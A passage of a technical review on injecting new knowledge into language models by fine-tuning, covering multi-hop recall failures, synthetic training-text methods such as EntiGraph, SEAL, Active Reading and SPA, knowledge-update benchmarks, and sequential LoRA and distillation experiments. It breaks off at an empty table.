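Fine-tuned models also struggle to combine two facts that they can recall separately. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with facts from biomedical and academic databases, of which the models knew 6 percent or less before fine-tuning. For example, the models learned that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and were then asked which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. After fine-tuning, six models with 1 to 8 billion weights recalled 97 to 100 percent of the single facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 percent of these chained questions.

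They did much better, at 77 to 98 percent, on questions about something that two facts have in common, such as a protein that carries both of two drugs. The answer to such a question also answers each of the single questions, so recall alone is often enough.

To find out why chaining fails, Dai and colleagues copied the model's internal vector for the entity in the question from one layer to another and let the calculation continue. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on chained questions rose to between 18 and 54 percent, although the copying added no information. They conclude that training stores new facts in early or late layers but not in the middle layers, which combine facts. These scores are an upper bound because the researchers chose the layers after seeing which ones worked. Copying a vector from an unrelated fact also raised the accuracy of three Qwen models, from 8–12 percent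 to 15–19 percent.

Based on this diagnosis, Dai and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the entity's vector in a middle layer towards its vector in a later one. This nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama models, without harming recall.

### Reasoning before answering

A model that writes out its steps can avoid some of this difficulty. Once it has written "The embryo expresses IGFBP3", the gene's name is in the context and the model can look up the drug as a single fact. When Dai and colleagues told the Qwen models to reason step by step, accuracy on chained questions rose from 12 to 39 percent in the largest model and from 8 to 13 percent in the smallest. But accuracy on questions about what two facts have in common fell from 77–80 percent to 24–40 percent. Telling a model to reason is therefore not a reliable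 fix, at least for small models.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to reason about facts in its own weights. They fine-tuned it on two nonsense hierarchies. A separate model then wrote examples of good reasoning about one hierarchy, in which it recalled related facts and checked possible answers. Gemini learned from these examples, then practised on more questions about that hierarchy through reinforcement learning, with no such practice on the other.

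On two-step deductions, the reasoning model did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. It also improved on the hierarchy that had no practice questions, so it had learned a general way to use its stored facts. Adding ready-made inferences to the training text, another common remedy, helped only with the hierarchy those inferences covered.

Reasoning helped a great deal on reversal questions when the model could reach the answer indirectly through other facts. When the model could only invert the stated fact, reasoning improved on plain fine-tuning but still did far worse than supplying the statements in the prompt. The celebrity set contains only questions of this second kind, and without reasoning the fine-tuned model failed on it even with 16 attempts per question.

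In one successful attempt, when asked to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the reasoning model went through the invented people one by one, recalled what it had learned about each, and rejected an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist. This gets around the problem because every check runs from name to description, the direction the model learned in training. The method fails if the right name never comes up or if the model misremembers a description, and accuracy on a single attempt was low. The researchers also helped by training the model to produce random names from the list of 120. A model can search this way through 120 people, or through the leaders of a political party, but not through everyone who might have become the mayor of a small town.

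### Multi-step questions about events of 2024

The experiments above mostly use invented or obscure facts. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) instead used Wikipedia's account of events in the United States in 2024. They tested three models of about 7 billion weights each, all trained on data from before those events. Two language models wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions that require combining several facts. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25 percent right.

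| Method | Accuracy, range over three models |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 28–33% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 32–39% |
| Retrieval | 65–75% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 81–88% |

Retrieval beat continued pretraining, as in the other experiments, but the recipe for continued pretraining may have widened the gap. The researchers split the articles into pieces of 1,000 tokens, yet they describe a limit of 300 tokens for all training sequences. If that limit applied here, the models saw little more than a third of the text. The test also favored retrieval because each question came from a single 200-token passage, so one successful search could supply everything needed. The two-fact questions of Thede and colleagues, by contrast, required the search to find two separate entries.

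Fine-tuning on questions and answers outperformed retrieval, but recall may have been enough to answer the test questions. Yang and colleagues trained on questions that one language model wrote and tested on questions that another wrote from the same passages, so many test questions probably asked about something a training question had already covered. The result therefore may not contradict the finding that models cannot combine facts learned in training.

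The fine-tuned models also had an extra component trained to choose among the options, which could have learned differences in how language models write right and wrong answers. The same training raised accuracy on QASC, an older set of school science questions with eight options, from a range of 34 to 46 percent to one of 78 to 87 percent. Much of that gain probably came from practice with the format, since the models had already been trained on a good deal of school science. A control trained on questions about unrelated events would show how much of the 81 to 88 percent depends on learning what happened in 2024, but Yang and colleagues report none.

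## Turning documents into training text that makes facts usable

A news report or policy document usually states each fact once, in one wording. Models learned little from continued pretraining on such documents in the comparisons so far, and the single wording may be a large part of the reason. To isolate its effect, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gives the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

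### Facts a model can recite but not answer questions about

After learning to predict the biographies, the model practised answering questions about half of the people. The test then asked about the other half, whose biographies the model had also read, but about whom it had never seen a question. In the simplest version, each person had one biography and the six sentences always came in the same order. The model learned to reproduce these texts almost perfectly, yet it answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions. A model more than five times larger, which read every biography 1,350 times, failed as well. Varying the text made the difference:

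| Biographies of each person in training | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, one order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find where the model stored facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear classifiers to read them from its internal vectors at several points in a biography. When the model had seen each biography in only one wording, a classifier could name the employer just 2 percent of the time until the last word before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date, town and university. That text is enough to predict the biography, because the birth date alone almost identifies a person when 100,000 people share 67,200 possible dates. But a question supplies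 only the name. The model answered questions about birth dates best, with 33 percent accuracy, and the birth date was the only fact that always came straight after the name.

When the biographies varied in wording and order, the classifiers could read all six facts from a vector near the start of the biography, before the text had stated any of them. A likely reason is that the employer sometimes comes first, with only the name before it, so the model can reduce its loss there only by learning to predict the employer from the name alone.

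Training on questions afterwards didn't make badly stored facts usable. Mixing the questions into the original training raised accuracy to 86.6 percent, even with one biography per person, but this isn't possible for a model that has already been trained. A more encouraging result for updates is that when only some of the people had varied biographies, accuracy also rose for the rest. A large model has read about thousands of celebrities in many wordings, so it may already tend to attach facts to names. A new fact may then need less varied wording than it did in these small models.

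### Four ways to generate the text

For real documents, a language model can write the variations. EntiGraph (Yang, Band et al., *Synthetic continued pretraining*, 2024) generates text about how the things in a document relate to each other. SEAL (Zweiger, Pari et al., *Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write its own training text. In Active Reading (Lin, Berges et al., *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, 2025), the model first decides how to study each document. SPA (Tang, Wang et al., *SPA*, 2026) applies seven fixed prompts repeatedly.

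The table gives each method's accuracy in percent, as reported in its own paper. All the trained models have 7 or 8 billion weights. The open-book column gives the accuracy of the unmodified model with the source text in its prompt or, for EntiGraph, with retrieval.

| Method and test | Source text | Generated text | Closed-book, before | Closed-book, after | Open-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
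| EntiGraph, long articles | 1.3 million tokens | 455 million tokens | 39.5 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| SEAL, Wikipedia paragraphs | 200 paragraphs | 5 texts per paragraph | 32.7 | 43.8 | not given |
| Active Reading, obscure Wikipedia facts | articles behind 3,449 questions | about 4 billion words | 7.4 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Active Reading, company filings | filings behind the questions | about 4 billion words | 6.0 | 26.8 | 44.4 |
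| SPA, Wikipedia paragraphs | the same 200 paragraphs | 120 million tokens | 31.3 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| SPA, long articles | 1.3 million tokens | 455 million tokens | 39.3 | 57.0 | not given |
| SPA, questions across news articles | 609 articles | 15 million tokens | 60.9 | 86.6 | not given |

EntiGraph starts from 265 articles and short books, each with 10 to 20 four-choice questions. GPT-4 lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes about how pairs or triples of them are related in it. Training on the original articles alone left Llama 3 8B slightly worse at answering the questions than before. Training on repeated paraphrases helped, but the gains soon slowed.

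Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple mathematical model. They assume that a language model memorizes the links its training text states and infers nothing more. If one sentence links A to B and another links B to C, the model never learns how A relates to C. EntiGraph picks two things at random and, if a chain of links joins them, writes text connecting the first to everything along the chain. After $t$ rounds, the share of links the model has learned is roughly

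$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the share of pairs that the source links directly, and $C$ depends on how many pairs some chain connects. The remaining pairs fall into groups, where $\mu(k)$ is the share in group $k$ and $a_k$ is the chance that one round adds a given link in that group. Because common links appear before rare ones, accuracy rises quickly at first, then by a steady amount for each doubling of the text, and finally levels off. The formula fits the measured accuracies closely, though a sum with this many adjustable terms would fit many rising curves. It also implies a ceiling on accuracy, because generated text cannot add a link that the documents do not imply.

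Training improved the model's accuracy about 80 percent as much as retrieval did. That comparison makes training look somewhat better than it is, because Llama 3 8B is weak at answering questions from text in its prompt. Retrieval put the right article in the prompt for 99.6 percent of questions, but Llama answered only 60 percent correctly, whereas GPT-4 answered 86 percent correctly when given the article. Combining training with retrieval brought Llama to 62.6 percent.

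SEAL begins with a paragraph from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions on Wikipedia. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes a list of the paragraph's implications, and a LoRA update trains it on the paragraph and the list. It then answers questions about the paragraph without seeing it. SEAL compares several candidate lists and uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write more like the one that led to the best answers. This training ran for two rounds of 50 paragraphs each. When the model then learned one paragraph at a time, its accuracy was 33.5 percent after training on the paragraph alone, 39.7 percent with lists it wrote before reinforcement learning, 46.3 percent with GPT-4.1's lists and 47.0 percent with SEAL's. The lists grew more detailed with training. Asking for longer lists also helped by itself, and reinforcement learning then added a similar margin.

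In Active Reading, the model proposes study strategies suited to the document, such as putting a period of history on a timeline, quizzing itself or drawing an analogy, and then writes training text following each one. For obscure Wikipedia facts, training on repeated copies of the articles raised accuracy only to 15.9 percent, paraphrases to 25.7 and generated questions and answers to 47.9. The generated questions and answers did worse than Active Reading even though their text contained the most answers to the test questions, so Lin and colleagues credit the greater variety of Active Reading's text.

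Active Reading matched open-book accuracy on Wikipedia facts, but a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 90.6 percent with the same articles in its prompt. The articles were also probably in Llama's original training data, so the method may have strengthened facts the model had already half learned. On company filings, Active Reading scored 66 percent on questions about stated figures, which is 78 percent of the open-book score of 85 percent. Over all the questions, which include calculations and logical reasoning, it reached only 60 percent of the open-book score.

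### From one paragraph to seven kinds of text

A SQuAD paragraph about Sunnyside, a neighborhood in southeastern Fresno, California, shows what SPA produces. In five sentences it says that Chestnut Avenue bounds Sunnyside on the west and that Kings Canyon Avenue and Clovis Avenue are its main roads. Part of it belongs to the city, but much is a "county island" governed by Fresno County. Builders developed most of it between the 1950s and the 1970s and have recently put up many new homes. The Sunnyside Country Club has a golf course by William P. Bell. Qwen2.5-7B turned this into the following:

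| Prompt | Generated text |
|---|---|
| Key concepts | Short explanations of Fresno, Sunnyside, the new homes and the country club |
| Mind map | An outline, with the golf course under the club and its designer under the golf course |
| Implications | Eight plain sentences, such as "It is bounded by Chestnut Avenue to the west." |
| Critical questions | A question on what the club suggests about the area, with the answer that it is desirable for recreation and luxury living |
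| Case study | A formal report with headings for location, administration, history and landmarks |
| Discussion | Two readers talking about the neighborhood's layout and its golf course |
| Teacher | An explanation for students new to the paragraph |

The generator repeats this, with some randomness, until each paragraph has 3,200 texts. The prompts tell it to keep to the source, but it doesn't always do so. The key-concepts text gives Kings Canyon Avenue and Clovis Avenue as the eastern and southern boundaries of Sunnyside, which the paragraph does not say. It also calls Fresno the fifth-largest city in California, which comes from the generator's own knowledge, and includes a guess that builders are putting up new homes because the old ones need modernizing. One invented detail among thousands of texts may do no harm, but the model would learn a misreading that the generator makes often.

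The examples also all name the golf course before its designer. Because of the reversal curse, training on text in this order does little to help a model answer "Which golf course in Fresno did William P. Bell design?" Some of the 3,200 texts may name the designer first by chance, but a prompt that asked for both orders would ensure that some do.

### Is the simple method really better?

Tang and colleagues call SPA a baseline, meaning a simple method that more complicated ones ought to beat. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 120 million tokens from each method, all generated from the same 200 paragraphs. SPA scored 91.3 percent, Active Reading 90.3, generated questions and answers 89.6, plain rephrasing 86.9 and SEAL 74.2. SPA's lead over Active Reading is about ten questions out of 974, which could be chance. There is stronger evidence that almost any rewriting works if there is enough of it.

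SEAL was ahead when there was little text but stopped improving as the amount grew. A standard file-compression program shrank SEAL's text to a nineteenth of its size and SPA's to less than a quarter, so SEAL's text is far more repetitive. SEAL's reward favors lists that help most when the model trains on a single list, and thousands of such lists largely repeat each other.

On the long articles, SPA beat EntiGraph by less than a percentage point, or by one to two points against a model that Tang and colleagues retrained on EntiGraph's published text. But SPA used a generator that costs about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4, and with a better generator its accuracy rose from 52.3 to 55.5 percent for the same amount of text.

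SEAL's scores in the two papers are not comparable. Tang and colleagues tuned the training settings for each small run and graded only the first paragraph of an answer, since the models often answered correctly and then rambled. These changes alone may explain much of the rise from 43.8 percent in SEAL's own paper to the 58.2 percent that Tang and colleagues obtained with five texts per paragraph.

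The questions that span several news articles are weaker evidence of reasoning than they appear, because the unmodified Qwen model scored 60.9 percent on them and Llama 3 8B scored 73.2 percent without seeing any of the articles. Either many answers are easy to guess or the scoring is lenient. SPA still added 15 to 26 points, but part of that gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form.

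### How much text a fact needs

Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, trained a Llama 2 model with a September 2022 knowledge cutoff on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024. They used the articles alone or with 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 rewritings of each, then asked the model four questions per article. Training on the articles alone improved accuracy modestly. Accuracy rose with every increase in the number of rewritings and was still rising at 40. With 40 rewritings in a mixture of simple, plain, dense and question-and-answer styles, the model matched the accuracy of retrieving whole articles and came within a few points of its score with the right article in the prompt.

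Using the same paraphrasing prompt for every rewrite gave lower accuracy, about the same as retrieving short passages. Some of the mixture's lead may come from its generated questions, because GPT-4o wrote both those questions and the test questions. Llama 2's own paraphrases were as useful as GPT-4o's, so an organization could generate the text with the model it is updating, without sending private documents to another company.

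The point where gains level off appears in the much larger runs by Tang and colleagues:

| Generated texts per paragraph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 58.2% |
| 27 | 70.7% |
| about 590 | 87.7% |
| 3,200 | 91.3% |

Between 27 and 590 texts per paragraph, each doubling adds about four points. Between 590 and 3,200, each doubling adds about one and a half, and by then the model has reached its open-book score. The long articles follow a similar pattern, scoring 52.3 percent at 27 million tokens and 57.0 percent at 455 million. The useful range for a short paragraph therefore seems to be dozens to several hundred varied texts. A paragraph usually contains several facts, so each text repeats many of them at once.

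At the upper end, the SQuAD and long-article runs both used roughly 100,000 generated tokens per test question, while retrieval would need only one copy of the paragraph.

Accuracy on a given fact also depends on how much else the model is learning. When Lin and colleagues added four and then sixteen times as many Wikipedia articles to the training set, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. The models gave plausible wrong answers, such as naming another year's winner when asked who won a certain engineering award in 2010. Lin and colleagues recovered the accuracy by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. In a final run, they generated a trillion tokens from all six million articles, about 170,000 per article. The model's score on the full SimpleQA test rose only from 7.3 to 23.5 percent, although that test includes questions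 with no Wikipedia source as well as the obscure Wikipedia questions used earlier.

### When the new fact contradicts an old one

The tests so far cover facts the model didn't know or had half forgotten, but under concept drift it already has a different answer. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, built a benchmark for this case, the Knowledge Update Playground (KUP). They had GPT-4o invent a plausible change for each of 1,000 real people, companies, products and institutions, such as Volvo moving the XC40 Recharge's software to its own operating system. They kept only changes for which the models accepted the old fact and rejected the new one. GPT-4o then wrote five news articles about each change, 3.3 million tokens in all, and Li and Goyal mixed them with 52.4 million tokens of real news about the same subjects.

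Ordinary continued pretraining on this collection taught Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B something about the changes, but when the old fact was among the choices, they usually picked it. Li and Goyal suspected that a question resembling the original training text brings back the old fact along with it. Their remedy, memory conditioned training, has the model write an encyclopedia-style account of the subject from memory. A random piece of that account, $m$ tokens long, goes in front of each training text, and the loss counts only the new text:

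$$L = -\sum_{n=m+1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

The model thus learns to continue from its old knowledge to the new fact, without training that would reinforce the old knowledge. At test time, all the trained models first wrote down what they remembered about the subject and then answered. The table gives the percentage of four-choice questions on which each model picked the new fact.

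| | Llama, old fact not offered | Mistral, old fact not offered | Llama, old fact offered | Mistral, old fact offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 41.5 | 34.5 | 17.3 | 4.2 |
| With rewritten articles | 41.1 | 58.9 | 19.7 | 40.4 |
| Memory conditioned training | 60.7 | 71.0 | 45.1 | 34.5 |
| Retrieval | 93.0 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 74.5 |

Memory conditioned training also raised scores on open questions about names, dates and other details, from 35 to 53 percent for Llama and from 47 to 64 percent for Mistral. Most of its benefit depends on the recall step. Without that step, Llama picked the new fact over the old only 7.6 percent of the time. But the recalled text is unreliable. Li and Goyal read 100 examples that had led to correct answers, and only 35 were free of invented details.

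The method failed on questions that require drawing a conclusion from the new fact. Li and Goyal wrote 60 of these by hand, choosing changes that both models had got right in the multiple-choice test. In one, the Edinburgh science festival gives up all private sponsorship. Asked which events Baillie Gifford, one of its sponsors, still supports, a trained model listed the festival first. The trained models' answers reflected the new fact 0.3 to 3.0 percent of the time and the old one 78 to 85 percent. Li and Goyal report the result as under 2 percent, although Mistral reached 3.0 percent after training on rewritten articles. With the right articles in the prompt, answers reflected the new fact 69.6 percent of the time. When a search had to find the articles, that fell to 16.8 percent, because nothing in the questions indicates what has changed.

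The 2 percent figure probably understates how well the models did. A correct list of Baillie Gifford's events would leave out the festival, and the scoring puts answers that don't mention the subject in a separate category. If all of those answers were correct, the trained models would score 15 to 22 percent. The share of answers that still relied on the old fact is a better measure, and it was high, at about four in five. Picking the new fact from four options is also weak evidence that a model had learned it, since some correct choices could have been guesses.

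KUP also gave the models far less varied text than the later methods do, with five articles per change and a single pass through the collection. The SPA experiments don't show whether hundreds of texts per change would help, and Tang and colleagues list rapidly changing knowledge among the cases they did not test. More text of the same kind might not be enough. SPA's implications for Sunnyside mostly restate the paragraph, but to answer the question about Baillie Gifford, a model needs text about what the change means for the sponsor.

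Later work has made some progress on getting models to draw conclusions from facts in the weights. Reasoning training by Chaudhry and colleagues brought two-step deductions close to open-book accuracy, but the categories were invented, so the model had not learned an earlier version of the facts. On ImprintBench, which includes facts that replace old ones, training-based methods still failed systematically in 2026.

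## Twenty invented facts written into one model in sequence

Varied training text helped models use new facts, but most of those experiments tested the model before it had learned anything else. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on a single invented fact, merged the update into the weights, and trained the updated model on the next fact. After twenty facts, they asked it about the first nineteen. The paper came out in July 2026, and a revision in October changed its title and some of its figures.

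In the main experiment, each fact gets its own LoRA correction of rank 16, which merging then adds to the weights for good. With the study's scaling factor of 2, a matrix that started as $W_0$ ends as

$$W_{20} = W_0 + 2\,(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + \dots + B_{20}A_{20})$$

The first correction, $B_1A_1$, is still in the sum at the end. If the model can no longer answer questions about the first fact, it is because the nineteen later terms have changed the sum's overall effect on those questions.

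### Stating a fact and using it

One of the invented facts is that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the facts, the training examples and the test questions in separate calls. The questions are of five types:

| Type | What the model has to do | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | State the fact | What is Zorvathine's phase behavior? | It melts below −10 °C |
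| Paraphrase | State it in answer to another wording | What happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | Act on it | How should solid Zorvathine be made liquid? | By cooling it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Combine it with other knowledge | Would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | Set it against the usual rule | How does Zorvathine respond to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal? | It melts |

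GPT-5.4-mini graded every answer in two ways. Strict grading requires the conclusion that the question asks for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that contains the relevant fact but not the conclusion. For example, an answer to the vessel question that gives only Zorvathine's melting point, below −10 °C, passes lenient grading but fails strict grading. Lenient accuracy minus strict accuracy measures how often the tested model states the relevant fact but doesn't use it.

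Under lenient grading, the original model scored 4 percent without the fact and 91 percent with the fact in its prompt. The questions are therefore nearly impossible to guess, but this small model can answer most of them when given the fact.

O'Neill and colleagues compared two kinds of training data. Repeated statement training shows the model the same sentence many times in two fixed formats. Varied example training uses 24 different texts for each fact: rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence in a practical situation, and a contrast with the ordinary rule. After learning one fact from repeated statements, the models scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. Varied examples reduced this gap to 3 or 4 points. The result was the same for LoRA and full fine-tuning of the 4-billion-weight model, and for LoRA on the 8-billion-weight version.

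A smaller gap doesn't by itself mean that a model uses facts better, because the gap would also shrink if the model became worse at stating them. An earlier version of the paper gives strict scores by type of question, which help to settle this:

| Strict accuracy | Repeated statements | Varied examples | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Application | 52% | 73% | 91% |
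| Composition | 40% | 60% | 83% |

Training on varied examples made the model somewhat worse at restating facts but added about 20 points on questions that require using them. Putting the facts in the prompt still scored much higher on both. The varied examples got 96 training steps per fact and the repeated statements only 24, but the extra steps don't explain the difference. When O'Neill and colleagues gave the repeated statements 192 steps, scores on application, composition and counterfactual questions did not consistently improve.

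The varied examples include worked consequences, so the model might have learned the conclusions instead of learning to draw them. To test this, O'Neill and colleagues trained on 24 prompts that only restate the fact in different ways, and the gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Each Zorvathine question names the metal, though, which makes the test easier than Li and Goyal's, where the questions contained no hint of what had changed.

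### What was left after twenty facts

After the twentieth fact was written in, the model's strict accuracy on the first nineteen was 1 percent when every fact came as a repeated statement and 46 percent when every fact came with varied examples. These scores are averages over three runs and exclude the counterfactual questions. On a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 percent. When a training method left a wide gap between the model's ability to state a fact and its ability to use it, the model also tended to lose more facts later. Across fifteen combinations of data, training method and type of update, the rank correlation between the gap after one fact and the accuracy kept after twenty was −0.68.

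According to the earlier version of the paper, models trained on repeated statements answered 65 percent of the questions about a fact correctly before they were trained on later facts. Afterwards they gave coherent answers taken from the wrong facts. For facts on which the model failed every question, 69 percent of the wrong answers contained something from a fact it had learned later. Asked how to melt Zorvathine, a model might describe whatever it had learned last.

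Part of the collapse to 1 percent comes from damage to the model as a whole. In the earlier version, models trained on twenty repeated statements fell from about 80 percent to between 3 and 37 percent on a set of general tests covering mathematics, multiple-choice questions and following a required format. Lighter training, with 24 steps per fact, left them at 54 percent, but they still kept only 6 percent of the earlier facts. O'Neill and colleagues then added a penalty for moving the model's output away from what it was just before each update. In that experiment, which had its own questions and training budget, retention of repeated statements rose from 1 percent to 36 percent, and the loss on the general tests shrank from 66 points to 5. However, the model learned each new fact less well, answering 49 percent of its questions correctly at the start. Training on repeated statements therefore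 works badly, but how badly depends a good deal on the rest of the training method.

In longer sequences, the decline continued more slowly. In the earlier version's run of one hundred facts with varied examples, accuracy on earlier facts levelled off at 25 to 28 percent. In a parallel run, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on all the facts so far after every twenty facts. This restored much of the general ability but did not improve retention. Models also forget when facts are added in batches. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) made four updates of 500 facts each, and the model kept 31 percent of its recall of the first batch.

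### Learning from a teacher that has the fact in its prompt

The figures of 1 and 46 percent come from supervised fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues also tried context distillation, in which the student learns to match a teacher that has the fact in its prompt.

Either the teacher or the student has to write the answers on which the training program compares them. In off-policy distillation the teacher writes them, and here it writes one answer per training prompt before training starts. In on-policy distillation the student writes a new answer at every training step, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the student's text. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) proposed this because a student trained only on a teacher's text has to continue from its own text when it is in use, including its own mistakes.

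The program measures the difference with the KL divergence, which can run in two directions. With $P_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $P_S$ for the student's, summed over the possible next words $w$,

$$\text{forward} = \sum_w P_T(w)\log\frac{P_T(w)}{P_S(w)}, \qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_w P_S(w)\log\frac{P_S(w)}{P_T(w)}$$

Forward KL weights each word by the teacher's probability, so the loss is high when the student gives a low probability to a word that the teacher gives a high one. Reverse KL weights each word by the student's probability, so the loss is high when the student gives a high probability to a word that the teacher gives a low one. Words that the student would almost never produce have little effect on it. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes forward KL as pushing the student to cover everything the teacher might say and reverse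 KL as letting it settle on one likely answer. Researchers usually pair forward KL with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's, but *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that the direction of the KL and the source of the text are separate choices.

The direction matters a great deal for a surprising fact. Suppose the text so far is "Zorvathine melts when it is", and that only two words can follow. The teacher, with the fact in its prompt, gives "cooled" 0.95 and "heated" 0.05. The student gives "cooled" 0.01 and "heated" 0.99. Under forward KL, the slope of the loss for the student's score for a word is $P_S - P_T$, which is −0.94 for "cooled". Under reverse KL it is

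$$P_S(w)\left[\log\frac{P_S(w)}{P_T(w)} - \text{reverse KL}\right] = 0.01 \times (-4.55 - 2.91) \approx -0.07$$

The push towards the right word is about thirteen times weaker. If the student had started with a probability of 0.0001 for "cooled", the push would have been nearly 800 times weaker. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) gives this formula as the reason that reverse KL is slow to teach a model words to which it gives low probability.

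O'Neill and colleagues gave all the distilled students the 24 varied prompts for each fact. The table shows strict accuracy on the first nineteen facts after the twentieth was written into the model.

| Training method | Accuracy on earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation, teacher's text, forward KL | 13% |
| Distillation, student's text, forward KL | 27% |
| Distillation, student's text, reverse KL | 31% |
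| Varied examples | 46% |

The student kept about twice as many answers when trained on its own text as when trained on the teacher's. Cho and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they distilled research papers into Qwen3-8B, one paper at a time. On questions about natural-language-processing papers, the model's word-overlap score was 0.16 without training, 0.30 after on-policy distillation with reverse KL and 0.41 after off-policy distillation with forward KL. With the paper in the prompt, it was 0.70.

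To find out why, they had models learn a list of 64 random codes that no model could know in advance. Reverse KL failed more often as the codes became harder to guess, whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. Training on student-written text failed on long codes. If the code is ABCD and the student starts with X, the rest of that example trains the model on what follows X, so it gets no practice with what follows A until it has learned the A. With teacher-written text, the model practises all four letters at once. Cho and colleagues propose a method that lets the teacher step in, and shifts the loss towards forward KL, only at words where the two models' predictions differ strongly. It raised the on-policy score from 0.30 to 0.44, level with the best of the other methods.

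The two rankings are compatible, because Cho and colleagues tested each model on the paper it had just learned, while O'Neill and colleagues tested theirs after further updates. A method that changes the model less for each new fact will teach that fact less firmly but also disturb earlier facts less. The earlier version of O'Neill's paper supports this reading, because in it reverse KL taught new facts less strongly than off-policy distillation but kept more than twice as many old ones. An invented fact about a metal also depends on one or two unexpected words, so the problem with long sequences hardly arises.

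The low distillation scores may be due more to the choice of teacher than to the method. The teacher for each fact was the current model, including all earlier updates, so any harm from one update affected the training for the next. By the twentieth fact, the earlier version reports, 35 to 46 percent of the distilled models' answers had degenerated into loops. O'Neill and colleagues then reran the sequence with a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher for every fact. Accuracy on earlier facts was 54 percent, against 21 percent with the moving teacher, and the score on the general tests rose by 2 points instead of falling by 31. This is the best result for a sequence of single facts in any version of the paper, but nearly half the answers about earlier facts were still wrong.

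### Keeping the updates apart

If forgetting comes from corrections that interfere with one another, it might help to make them act on different parts of the model's vectors. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, proposed a way to do this called O-LoRA. Each LoRA correction works through a small set of directions in the model's vector space. O-LoRA leaves the old corrections frozen and adds a term to the loss of the new one:

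$$L_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{j,k} (a_j \cdot b_k)^2$$

Here $a_j$ are the directions of the earlier corrections and $b_k$ are those of the new one. The term is zero when every new direction is at right angles to every old one. Wang and colleagues trained a model on five text-classification tasks in a row. Its average accuracy at the end was 75.8 percent with O-LoRA and 66.4 percent with separate corrections but without this term.

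Penalizing overlap between corrections didn't help with the invented facts. O'Neill and colleagues applied the penalty to each correction's input directions, which reduced the average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Strict accuracy on application and composition questions about earlier facts was 46.7 percent with the penalty, 44.4 percent without it and 45.6 percent with ordinary merged LoRA. With three runs, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

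The overlap was already tiny, so the penalty had little to remove. Qwen3-4B's vectors have 2,560 entries, and on a common version of this measure two random sets of 16 directions in such a space overlap by 16/2,560, or about 0.006. The corrections were already nearly as separate as random ones. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, likewise found that O-LoRA brought no significant gain on a sequence of image-classification tasks, where ordinary LoRA updates already lay at wide angles to each other. Almost perpendicular corrections can still interfere because a question about Zorvathine produces a vector with components in many directions, including some that the correction for a later fact uses.

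The earlier version of O'Neill's paper describes a more targeted attempt. The researchers used the gradients of the loss to estimate which part of each training step would hurt recall of earlier facts, and removed that part. This estimate predicted the effect of the next step well (a correlation of 0.80) but not what the model would have forgotten by the end of the sequence. Retention rose by 1.4 points, no more than when the researchers removed a random part of the same size.

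### Later training decides what survives

In the comparison of 1 percent with 46 percent, the old and new facts always came in the same form. Varied examples might have made the old facts harder to overwrite, or made the new facts less likely to overwrite them. To separate these effects, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one original fact into the model, then the same ten later facts in the same order. They tested all four combinations of repeated statements and varied examples for the original fact and the later ones. They repeated this for 24 original facts, with three runs each. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact after the ten later facts were written.

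| | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
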